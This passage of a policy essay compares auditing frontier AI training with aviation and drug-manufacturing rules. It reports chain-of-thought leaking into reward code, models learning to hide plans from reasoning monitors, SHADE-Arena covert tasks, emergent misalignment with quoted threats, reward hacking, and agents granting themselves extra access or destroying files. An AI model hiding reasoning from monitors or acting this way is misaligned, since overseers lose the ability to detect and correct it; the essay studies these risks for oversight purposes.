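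The tree also has to include models that supplied data, because tracing only the weights would miss what a model inherits from other models' transcripts. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. Early in its training, the model learned from transcripts of older models, which had learned from transcripts of still older ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their written reasoning.

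### The run record and the people who check it

The whole batch record carries over to model training, and parts of it become easier to keep because a training program can record its own settings. Staff would add what they saw, what they considered, and who made each decision. They should write these entries when they make the decision, as drug makers do, before they know whether it worked.

Even the check on a drug batch's yield has a counterpart in model training. An auditor can multiply the number of training steps by the batch size to get the number of tokens the model processed, then compare this with the declared amount of data. The auditor can also compare the computing time the company used with the time the declared run should have taken. For Marin's larger model, the figures would match only if the record included the abandoned cooldown.

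A second-person check needs more adjustment, because a worker in a tablet factory can watch a colleague weigh the lactose, but nobody can watch a program score millions of attempts. Instead, a second engineer can review the reward code before anyone uses it and then examine a sample of its inputs and scores. US drug rules already accept a similar arrangement, in which a machine does a step and a person checks it.

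Deviation reports also change, because a frontier training run is not repeated. A drug maker that departs from its recipe can return to it for the next batch, but every departure in a frontier run becomes part of how that model was made. For example, after staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added several environments that penalised the model for actions such as giving itself extra access or destroying files to get round an obstacle. The company explained that its existing environments had not covered these situations well enough. It wrote the new ones without repeatedly adjusting them to improve test scores, so that the tests would remain informative. A good deviation report would likewise give the cause, the remedy, and the remedy's effect on later checks.

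Such a report is only possible if the declaration is specific enough to depart from.

Independent release carries over least well. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model as an agent. The review comes at the right point, but a drug maker's quality unit also has limits to judge the product against and the legal authority to reject it.

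A European qualified person who doubts a batch of medicine can refuse to certify it, but outside reviewers of AI systems have no equivalent power. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the section did not adequately support that claim, but it could only publish this opinion.

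A developer could give someone outside the training team the power to block a release. That person could certify that the run record is complete and that every departure from the declared plan has an explanation. Drug makers also have to certify that the product meets its specification, but most of what a general-purpose model does has no specification.

### How reasoning reached Anthropic's reward code

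Recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Reading it is one way to notice a model planning something it should not do. If the reward depends on this text, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and carry it out anyway. Developers therefore try to calculate the reward without using the reasoning.

On 5 December 2025, Anthropic (2025) amended its published description of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The statement covers only that model and does not bind Anthropic for later ones, but it is close to the kind of rule an auditor could check.

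Four months later, Anthropic disclosed that it had broken this practice while training Mythos Preview. A technical error in some environments let the reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). These episodes covered operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. In some cases the reasoning reached a preference model, which scores answers by imitating human judgements. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

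Anthropic does not know how much difference the error made, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason without showing its work or to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, one of its tests, a model must complete a hidden side task without being detected. Among attempts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable in general, so the increase does not show that the error was responsible. In another test, replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase did not harm its performance on mathematics problems, which suggests that it was not hiding useful information in the exact wording.

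Before training, Anthropic checked its environments for ways to earn a reward without doing the task and for instructions that did not match the scoring. These checks caught many faults but missed some, and Anthropic has not measured how effective they are. An environment could pass both checks and still show the model's reasoning to the reward code.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also been able to see the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether staff should avoid this.

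Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, estimates that noticing the larger error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable check for new environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks. These figures are informed guesses, since Redwood calls its account of what happened inside the company wild speculation. It guesses that the error occurred because many groups were writing environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for ensuring that every environment kept the reasoning hidden.

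The statistical part of the estimate is stronger. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes have the fault, 100 examples will include about eight of them, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 4,000. This check works only if the person reading the examples knows that visible reasoning counts as a fault. Sampling would have been a poor way to find the smaller Opus 4.6 error. At a rate of 0.01%, a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including an affected episode, and a 95% chance requires about 30,000 examples.

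### What OpenAI found when it scanned old runs

In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It had built an automatic system to detect this kind of training and scanned its previous runs. It found that graders, the language models that read and score each attempt, had seen the reasoning during parts of several released models' training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts.

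OpenAI concluded that accidentally giving graders access to its models' reasoning during training had probably not made that reasoning much less informative. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* sets out the evidence. The access had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. A test score for how well a monitor could use the models' reasoning also stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found that this test score did not change, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

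Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. But the tests could miss a small, specific effect. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in one out of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those. The fault would then influence about 15 attempts in every million. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without any other change in its reasoning or any change in the test score. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something like this at perhaps 3%.

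OpenAI had also run experiments to see how much of this training it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and they did not produce the changes the researchers were looking for. Redwood Research found this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. It was less sure that rare admissions of bad intentions would be equally resistant.

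The total amount of reinforcement learning matters a great deal to the argument in OpenAI's post, but the company left it out because it is commercially sensitive. According to Redwood Research, a reader who suspected OpenAI of selecting evidence that favored it would have no reason to be convinced. An auditor with confidential access to the run records could check the total without publishing it.

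### The case under aviation rules

If Anthropic had worked under something like DO-178C, its plans would have included a rule that no reward may depend on the model's reasoning. Its coding standards would have covered how to keep reward and reasoning separate when writing an environment. Each environment's reward code would have been a configuration item, linked to the rule and to a test of it.

Redwood Research describes a suitable test, in which an engineer changes only the reasoning in some recorded attempts and checks whether the reward changes. Some graders' scores vary slightly between runs, so the engineer has to look for differences larger than that variation. An environment that failed would stay out of the baseline, and the test would probably have exposed the error before Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 trained on the environment.

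Redwood Research points out that sampling is harder at that stage because the developer may not yet have a representative set of environments. Configuration management avoids the problem by requiring a complete list, so a reviewer can ask for the test result for each environment, no matter how many groups wrote the environments. This works because the fault was in ordinary code, which people wrote to do something specific.

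The smaller Opus 4.6 error would have been another chance to catch the problem. Under DO-178C, the engineers would have written a problem report, and analyzing the correction should have led them to ask whether other environments had the same weakness. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process at that point. Whether this would have prevented the problem in Mythos Preview depends on how far its training had already gone.

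Somebody would also have to decide when to close the report. Anthropic published a later risk report on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The trading platform Webull says Anthropic estimated in that report that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%. If those figures are right, the problem continued after the April disclosure, and the rate may not have improved from 8%, because 2.7% is a minimum. An auditor would also need to know whether the rule still prohibited all leakage or now allowed it in less than 0.1% of episodes.

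Aviation rules are less helpful for the models that Anthropic had already trained. If the faulty environments were in use from the start of reinforcement learning, the last clean checkpoint would predate that stage, and repeating the work from there, as DO-178C requires, would mean redoing all of the reinforcement learning.

The alternative is to leave the fault in place and justify it, as an avionics supplier can. Anthropic did something similar when it said that the errors it had found did not pose significant safety risks in a model this capable, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Aviation safety engineers would judge that argument by working out what the fault could do to the aircraft, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for a model that has learned to present its reasoning differently.

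### The case under drug rules

A drug maker would be more likely to catch the error during the first affected run than before it. Its master record would state the rule and require staff to sample the process at set times, for example by reading 100 of the reward code's inputs each day. Staff should have noticed an error with a rate of 8% on the first day. A random daily sample would probably have missed the smaller error near the end of training, so Redwood Research suggests auditing especially influential stages separately.

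Staff would then stop using the faulty environments, record the deviation and investigate. The investigation would have to cover other products that might share the problem. OpenAI did this when it scanned its old runs, as did Anthropic when it traced its error to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A full investigation would also look for models trained on transcripts from the affected models. Redwood Research thinks training on such transcripts may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading, because a later model could inherit uninformative reasoning even if its own training followed every rule.

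The quality unit would then have to decide what to do with the product. US law would be strict, since breaking the required process is itself the violation. Applied literally, that rule would have kept three of Anthropic's models off the market. European rules leave more room for judgement.

OpenAI decided to retrain GPT-5.4 Instant, much as a manufacturer in that position might make a clean version and compare it with the original. The two versions can be compared using OpenAI's tests of monitorability, which *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will deceive someone. OpenAI has published many of these tests so that other developers can use them, and has added results for several older models to those models' published descriptions. To use monitorability as a specification,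 a developer would have to set the lowest acceptable score before training.

The drug rules don't help in choosing that limit. When the FDA found NDMA in valsartan, it could estimate how many extra cancers a given dose would cause. No such estimate exists for graded reasoning. Redwood Research points out that these companies may do so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds the total in most of the published experiments.

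A fault in a model may also interfere with the test for it, whereas NDMA had no effect on the laboratory equipment that eventually detected it. A model that has learned to omit incriminating thoughts from its reasoning may look safer to a monitor that reads the reasoning, and the model could pass a specification based on that monitor because of the fault.

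## What fails when the result of training is not specified in advance?

Anthropic and OpenAI at least knew which rule they had broken when their graders saw the models' reasoning. For most of what a general-purpose model does, nobody has written a rule. An auditor could therefore confirm every line of a run record and still not know how the model will behave. The argument runs as follows:

1. Checking a process tells you about the product only if something links the two.
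2. In avionics, engineers make the link by tracing code to requirements. In medicine, manufacturers make it by repeating a process and testing the batches against a specification.
3. Frontier training has neither link.
4. An auditor who confirms the record of a training run therefore learns little about how the model will behave.

The Boeing 737 MAX supports the opening claim because its MCAS software met its requirements and the aircraft was still unsafe. The claim about avionics and medicine summarises how those systems work. The conclusion and the claim that frontier training has neither link both need more evidence.

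### Tracing a weight to a requirement

In *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues from Airbus and the University of Toulouse found no equivalent in machine learning of the link between software and requirements that avionics relies on. They point out that a trained network is a long calculation with weights, and that no weight corresponds to a requirement.

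They also doubt that engineers could write complete requirements. For software that spots runways in camera images, nobody can describe every way a runway might look in all weather and light. Developers instead use millions of images and hope that these fill the gaps in the description. Training may then introduce behaviour that the usual checks can neither measure nor prevent.

Vidot and colleagues considered only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before installation. Their runway detector also performs only one task. A language model is not limited to one task, so its requirements would be much harder to complete.

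Structural coverage exposes untested code in a cockpit alert, but it does not show what a model has learned. The program that applies the model's weights is fairly short, and almost any prompt will run most of it, so full coverage would show only that the multiplication works.

### What developers can predict

Loss is one result of a training run that developers do predict well. It falls smoothly as a model gets larger and trains on more data with more computation, and the formulas that describe this are called scaling laws. A developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to a much larger model, as Marin did before its 129-billion-weight run.

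A developer can set a target loss and a tolerance before training, much as a manufacturer does in a drug specification. But loss measures how well a model predicts text, and users care instead about what the model can do.

The link from loss to ability is much less reliable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study of models of different sizes. They looked for a relationship of the form *y = a* exp(*cx*) + *b*, where *y* is the test score and *x* measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the 46 tests (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell as the models got better at predicting text, changed direction, or stayed flat and then jumped.

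Small choices could also reverse a result. One training dataset seemed better for CoQA, a question-answering test, when the researchers measured prediction on web pages, but another seemed better when they measured it on computer code. On a second test, one group's models followed a clean trend while another group's did not, although the groups had used several of the same datasets.

Lourie and colleagues used existing models and acknowledge that better methods may make prediction easier. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes some progress on a narrower claim. In that research, loss corresponded to ability as long as the pretraining data stayed the same, even when the model's size, architecture and training settings changed. A developer that keeps to its declared data could therefore make better predictions than one that changes the data halfway through training, as Meta and Marin did.

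All of these tests measure abilities that somebody thought to test. A developer cannot fit a curve to a behaviour that nobody has measured in the smaller models.

### Training the same model twice

Drug makers validate a process by repeating it, so it matters whether repeating a training run produces a similar model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using models small enough to train many times.

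The researchers started with 75 models of a billion weights each, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets (data recipes). The three models for a dataset differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They then made two safety fine-tuned versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. Each of these answered about 3,200 jailbreaks 20 times each. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model that should refuse.

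The researchers measured how closely each pair of models agreed on which prompts to refuse, using a correlation where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with separate fine-tuning | 0.984 |
| The same data and seed, with separate pretraining runs | 0.844 |
| The same data, with different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

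The figure for repeating a seed comes from one data recipe, and the other figures are averages over all 25 recipes. Two models trained on the same data were only slightly more alike than two trained on different data. An auditor with a perfect record of the data would therefore know little about which harmful requests a particular model would answer.

The record would be more useful for estimating how often the model gives in overall. The data recipe accounted for about 49% of the variation between models in this rate, although the uncertainty was wide. The pretraining run accounted for another 32%, and the order of the fine-tuning examples for the rest. Even so, when the researchers compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged by six-model averages for each recipe. A developer who tests a recipe on one small model could easily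 misjudge it.

Other researchers have found more consistency. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of models with up to 410 million weights. Training mostly followed the same course whatever the seed, with a few outliers. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the average test score of a 3-billion-weight model varied by only half a point across three seeds. On a separate test of grammar, the spread was 1.6 points.

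Repeated fine-tuning runs can give different results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and scored the models on 1,000 questions. The choice of questions alone implied an uncertainty of ±3.4 percentage points. The variation between training runs was about twice as large, and the team realised it had been reporting differences too small to measure.

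These results are compatible, because two models can have the same average score while failing on different questions. For example, a model that refuses to help with a weapon but gives bad tax advice may score the same as one that helps with the weapon and gives good tax advice. A safety auditor often cares about which questions a model fails.

Nobody knows how far this applies to the largest models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that models trained with different seeds first became more alike and then diverged. Later in training, larger models slowly became more alike again, but smaller ones did not. Frontier models may therefore vary less than the models Chang and colleagues tested, but finding out would require training several of them.

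### When a small dataset changes everything

Variation between runs would matter less if the developer could predict what each recorded step would do, but a step can have unexpected effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on computer code with security flaws. Afterwards, the model sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in response to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not show this effect.

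The effect was real but smaller than the best-known figure suggests. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the original researchers had picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 openly available models. They asked each model to complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what it would do to someone who had betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, one model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models did so consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Three others became misaligned with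 one random seed but not with the other.

A run record for this fine-tuning could be complete and accurate, listing 5,400 examples of code, batches of 128 and a single pass through the data, which took 43 steps. Before 2025, an auditor could have confirmed all of it and had no reason to expect a model that threatens people. Somebody who read the examples might have noticed the security flaws, but would probably have worried only that the model would write insecure code.

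Researchers have since found the effect in other settings. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on chemistry answers that people had posted on a public website. The most unpopular answers made the model broadly misaligned, and the most popular ones did too, to a lesser extent. An auditor would have had trouble recognizing the popular answers as a hazard.

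The effect also occurs in reinforcement learning, as Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The experiments in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used tasks that a model could cheat on to earn its reward, with four or five training runs for each setting. Learning to cheat made the models more misaligned in general. The researchers tried to prevent this by first training the model on invented documents meant to give it a protective belief. Tests suggested that the model had adopted the belief, but they did not predict its response to the later training, which made it misaligned anyway.

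Training remains partly predictable despite these results. Zhang and colleagues could predict 20% to 50% of the variation between questions from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment. This technique involves telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, so that it is less likely to generalise from it. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned, so stopping training early often avoided the misalignment. But the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36, depending on the model and the seed, and they had to test the checkpoints to find it.

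An auditor can learn little from a training record alone, but the record becomes more useful as researchers learn which training steps are dangerous. A developer that kept good records before 2025 can now search them for insecure code and retest the models trained on it. Drug regulators did something similar when they learned how NDMA could form in valsartan.

### Repeating the work from the affected point

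Two standard avionics procedures are also hard to apply. One is DO-178C's rule of repeating work from the first step an error affected.

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so an early mistake affects every later step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes pretraining the company's larger model on 33 trillion tokens. If the engineers had found a bad document in the first trillion tokens after training finished, going back to the checkpoint before it would have meant repeating about 97% of the pretraining and all of the later stages.

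No developer will retrain a model from scratch over one bad document, because training even a small model takes a lot of computing. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment with ten models of 7 billion weights, each of which took about 15,000 hours of processor time. DeepSeek's larger model uses 49 billion of its weights for each token, seven times as many, and trains on an enormous amount of text.

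Developers usually train the model further to correct the fault. The result is a derivative baseline in that its parent and the change are both recorded. It lacks the assurance that a derivative baseline gives in avionics, because the fault stays in the model's history and developers can only find out by testing whether the correction worked. If the fault arose in a late stage, such as a short fine-tuning, returning to an earlier checkpoint is still practical, so frequent checkpoints are worth keeping.

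### Rebuilding the weights from the archive

The other procedure is rebuilding the product from its archive, which may not give a developer the same weights the second time.

Repeating the same training run can give a different result because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each number. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Training involves a huge number of such sums, and many processors work on each one. They often add the parts in whatever order they arrive, which varies from run to run.

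*DASH* (2026) repeated one stage of the training calculation ten times with identical inputs and found differences of around 0.0001 in the values used to adjust the model's weights. These differences grow because each training step builds on the last. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in effects this small can produce meaningfully different models.

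Chang and colleagues retrained one of their models twice from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. The new models agreed with the original, and with each other, only slightly more than models with different seeds did. Using the same hardware and software for both new runs made no detectable difference.

Engineers have made quick progress on making training calculations reproducible. *DASH* reports exactly matching results when processors are forced to add numbers in a fixed order. DeepSeek built its V4 training system this way because hardware faults and the causes of loss spikes are much easier to find when engineers can reproduce them exactly. It describes the slowdown as minimal. The larger V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, so reproducible calculation is no longer confined to small experiments.

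Differences in equipment are another obstacle. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) identifies the way a model is split between processors as a source of variation, and offers a method that gives the same answer however many processors share the work. This matters in reinforcement learning because one system generates the model's attempts and another trains on them, and the two may split the model differently. An archive also has to remain usable after the processors it was made on have been replaced. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results on three generations of processor, but only for one type of calculation in a finished model, not for a complete training run.

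Methods for exact reproduction can be slow. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an early method for running a finished model that cut throughput by about 61.5%, and a later one that cut it by about 34%. The paper calls exact reproduction a "tractable engineering problem" and reports that the methods now extend to reinforcement learning.

Rounding is therefore becoming a weaker excuse for not rerunning training, and the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation. If training is exactly reproducible, an auditor can avoid repeating all of it by picking two neighbouring checkpoints at random, rerunning the steps between them and comparing the resulting weights with the developer's. Rerunning a thousandth of DeepSeek's pretraining would mean processing 33 billion tokens instead of 33 trillion, which is still a lot of computation.

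A matching result would be strong evidence that the record of those steps is true. It would not validate the process in the pharmaceutical sense, because a run that copies every random choice must produce the same model, so it cannot show how much the recipe's results vary. To measure that variation, the developer would have to change the seed. The auditor would still not know whether the model behaves well.

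### Writing requirements for behaviour

One reply is that developers do specify their models' behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, both published, describe how the companies want their models to treat users, handle dangerous requests and deal with conflicting instructions. These documents are requirements of a kind, and an auditor can hold the developer to them.

The reply works best for narrow rules. Suppose a developer declares before training that its model must refuse at least 99% of a hidden set of 5,000 requests for help with biological weapons. The declaration contains a test and a threshold, so the model can fail. The developer can also link the rule to the training data meant to teach it and to the test that checks it.

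The comparison with medicine has a weakness. Drug makers need repeated batches partly because they cannot test every tablet they sell. A developer can test the exact weights it will release, so it does not need to show that a second run would pass. The lack of a specification is therefore a bigger problem for judging a particular model than the lack of repeated runs. Repetition still matters if the developer wants to use the results of one run as evidence about the next.

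Other rules are much harder to turn into tests. Two careful people may disagree about whether a model was "honest" when it left out an awkward fact, or whether it was right to refuse a question about medicines. Developers often use another model to judge many such cases, and the judge can be wrong. In the jailbreak experiment, the automatic judge's labels put the rate at which the models gave in at about 53%. The researchers lowered this estimate to about 28% after checking a sample of the labels.

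A written specification sets real requirements for the behaviour it defines precisely, but it cannot show that the model does nothing else. Without a way to trace the model's weights back to the specification, the model could pass every test derived from it and still do something dangerous that nobody thought to mention.

### The exception for clinical trials

A second reply is that drug regulators do not always require process validation. Section 19 of FDA's *Q7A Good Manufacturing Practice Guidance for Active Pharmaceutical Ingredients*, the American edition of an ICH guideline from November 2000, covers active ingredients for clinical trials. It calls process validation "normally inappropriate" when a company makes a single batch, or when changes during development make it hard to repeat a batch exactly.

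Frontier training fits both descriptions. The developer makes one model and often changes the process along the way. For trial ingredients, the guideline relies on other safeguards, and most of them have a plausible counterpart in training:

| Requirement for trial ingredients | Possible counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| A quality unit independent of production approves or rejects each batch | Someone outside the training team approves or rejects each model |
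| Staff document production in notebooks or batch records, including scientific observations | A run record with the engineers' observations |
| Staff record every change to production, specifications or tests | A dated entry for each change to the data, the settings or the tests |
| Staff calibrate their instruments against a reference | Staff compare automatic judges with human ones |
| Staff keep reserve samples of every batch | The developer archives checkpoints |
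| Labels identify the material as investigational | Users learn that the model is experimental |

The guideline allows for the limits of what a company can know at this stage. Yields may vary more than in commercial production, and the company is not expected to investigate each variation. Its test methods need not have been validated, but they should be scientifically sound.

This is good evidence that a cautious regulator can accept records and controls in place of validation, but weaker evidence that a developer can release a frontier model to the public on that basis. The exception ends when a company makes batches for commercial use, even small ones. Until then, the drug goes to trial participants, whose doctors watch for harm, whereas a popular AI model may reach millions of people within days.

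The exception also removes only one of the links between process and product. Companies still have to test raw materials and active ingredients, and the trial itself tests what the drug does to people. A closer equivalent to such a trial would be a limited release to a small group of users, with careful monitoring and a final decision about whether to go further. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected customers had the small group, but the drug rules would not let a company treat the next, wider release as another trial.

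### Attesting only to what happened

An auditor can attest to how a developer trained a model without predicting how the model will behave. The auditor could sign a statement that the developer trained the model as declared and did nothing significant that it had not declared. This statement is about the past, so it can be true even if the result of training was not specified in advance and the model's behaviour surprises everyone.

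The attestation may still be worth having, partly because it makes behavioural tests more informative. A high score on a safety test means less if the model trained on the answers. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is less reassuring if training rewarded the model for making that reasoning look good. An auditor who can use the attestation to rule out both problems has better grounds for trusting the results, even though the attestation contains no prediction of how the model will behave.

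A model's behaviour can also help confirm its training history. Chang and colleagues found that a model's pattern of refusals identified its pretraining run. They compared 75 models with a second set that had the same pretraining but a separate round of fine-tuning, and matched every one correctly. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they were right 98% of the time. An auditor might use this test to check that a released model came from the declared run. A checksum could not do this after further fine-tuning, because the weights would have changed. But the researchers used the same fine-tuning recipe both times, so the method may fail when a developer uses a different one.

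Proving that a model had no training beyond the declared steps is harder than confirming that those steps took place, because one undeclared dataset could make the attestation false. Even a true attestation is easy to misread, since a signature on a model's paperwork looks like approval of the model. Betley and colleagues' misaligned GPT-4o could have received a true attestation, as long as they had declared the insecure code they trained it on.

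## How do aviation and medicines regulators treat machine-learned components?

Aviation and medicines regulators are generally prepared to accept a machine-learned component if it does one defined task under stated conditions and has stopped learning before anyone relies on it. Aircraft makers want to use neural networks that recognise objects in camera images, drug factories want models that pick out defective tablets, and medical device companies retrain software that is already on sale. Most of the regulators' rules are still drafts. As of late 2026, the main exception is the FDA's guidance on medical devices, which is final but only a recommendation.

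### The plans for aircraft

The usual methods for showing that aircraft equipment is safe assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) acknowledges that this assumption is hard to extend to a system that has learned its task. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning goes further and rules out relying on traditional design assurance for such systems.

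The roadmap does not change the airworthiness rules, which already require any system to do its job without introducing an unacceptable hazard, whether or not it contains a neural network. But the industry has no accepted way to show this for a learned component, so each company has to work out a method and agree on it with the FAA. This allows new approaches, but the company cannot be sure what the agency will accept.

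The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses of AI and adapt its methods as it gains experience. It also wants engineers to treat AI as an algorithm rather than a colleague, partly so that the people who designed it remain responsible for it. It cites the latest collision avoidance standard as an example of machine learning already in use. In that standard, learned models of risk replaced an algorithm that engineers had designed around particular scenarios.

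EASA has gone further towards writing rules. It first published a non-binding concept paper, which divides the work into analysing the system's trustworthiness, assuring the data and training, addressing human factors, and limiting whatever risk remains. On 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), it opened a consultation on detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. EASA wrote them in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them. Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the subjects.

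That proposal is a general framework. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, to apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Until both steps are complete, a supplier can use the texts to anticipate what EASA will probably ask for, but cannot show compliance with them.

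The closest equivalent to DO-178C for machine learning is a joint standard that the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and its European partner EUROCAE calls ED-324. A committee of companies, authorities and universities has been working on the subject since 2019. In slides for an FAA meeting, the committee gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). But EUROCAE's annual report, published that month, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). By then, the committee had published only a statement of concerns and a set of definitions.

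### From runway photographs to a frozen model

Vidot and colleagues considered a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft approaches. A supplier of such a system cannot describe every possible view of a runway, but it can write down the conditions in which the system is supposed to work.

EASA calls the conditions in which a learned component has to function its operational design domain. The supplier might list four levels of daylight, five kinds of weather, six types of runway and ten bands of distance, which makes 1,200 combinations. If it requires at least 500 correctly labelled photographs of each combination, it needs at least 600,000 in total.

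These are requirements on data, and they serve some of the same purposes as detailed requirements for ordinary code. A reviewer can pick one combination, such as a wet runway at dusk from three kilometres, and ask for the training photographs, the test photographs and the test result. If a combination has no photographs, the reviewer can find that gap before anyone flies the aircraft.

The supplier can then put the whole chain under configuration control, with rough equivalents for the items in a conventional baseline:

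| Conventional software | Runway detector |
|---|---|
| Detailed requirements | Operating conditions, and the number and quality of photographs for each combination |
| Source code | Training photographs, their labels, the training program and its settings |
| Executable | Frozen weights, converted to run on the aircraft's computer |
| Tests written from requirements | Photographs held back from training, for each combination |
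| Structural coverage | Share of combinations with enough photographs |

The supplier has to test both the trained model and the converted version that will fly, because converting the model could change its results. An aircraft's computer may store each weight with fewer digits than the computers used for training, and the rounding could change the result for a faint or distant runway.

The table also shows where the substitution is weak. The trail goes from the requirement to the photographs to the test results, skipping the weights. If all the photographs of snow came from one airport, the network might have learned to recognise that airport's buildings. Every snow combination would still be full, and testing on photographs held back from the same collection would not reveal the problem.

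The list of conditions can also omit something nobody thought of, such as smoke from a burning field, and then no combination includes it. Adding smoke as a yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations to 2,400, so a supplier cannot add every condition it can imagine. The problem is manageable for a camera that looks for runways, because pilots and engineers know a great deal about what affects the view.

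### Why the model has to stop learning

The FAA separates "learned AI", which stays fixed in service, from "learning AI", which keeps adapting. It wants different safety methods for the two because only the first remains under the designer's direct control. The agency warns that a system that is still learning may get worse and weaken its original safety case (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*).

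There is also a practical reason not to let each aircraft learn from its own flights. A fleet of 500 would soon have 500 versions of the runway detector, and the test results would not apply exactly to any of them. EASA could not have ordered airlines to remove one software version from their A320s if each aircraft had been running a different one.

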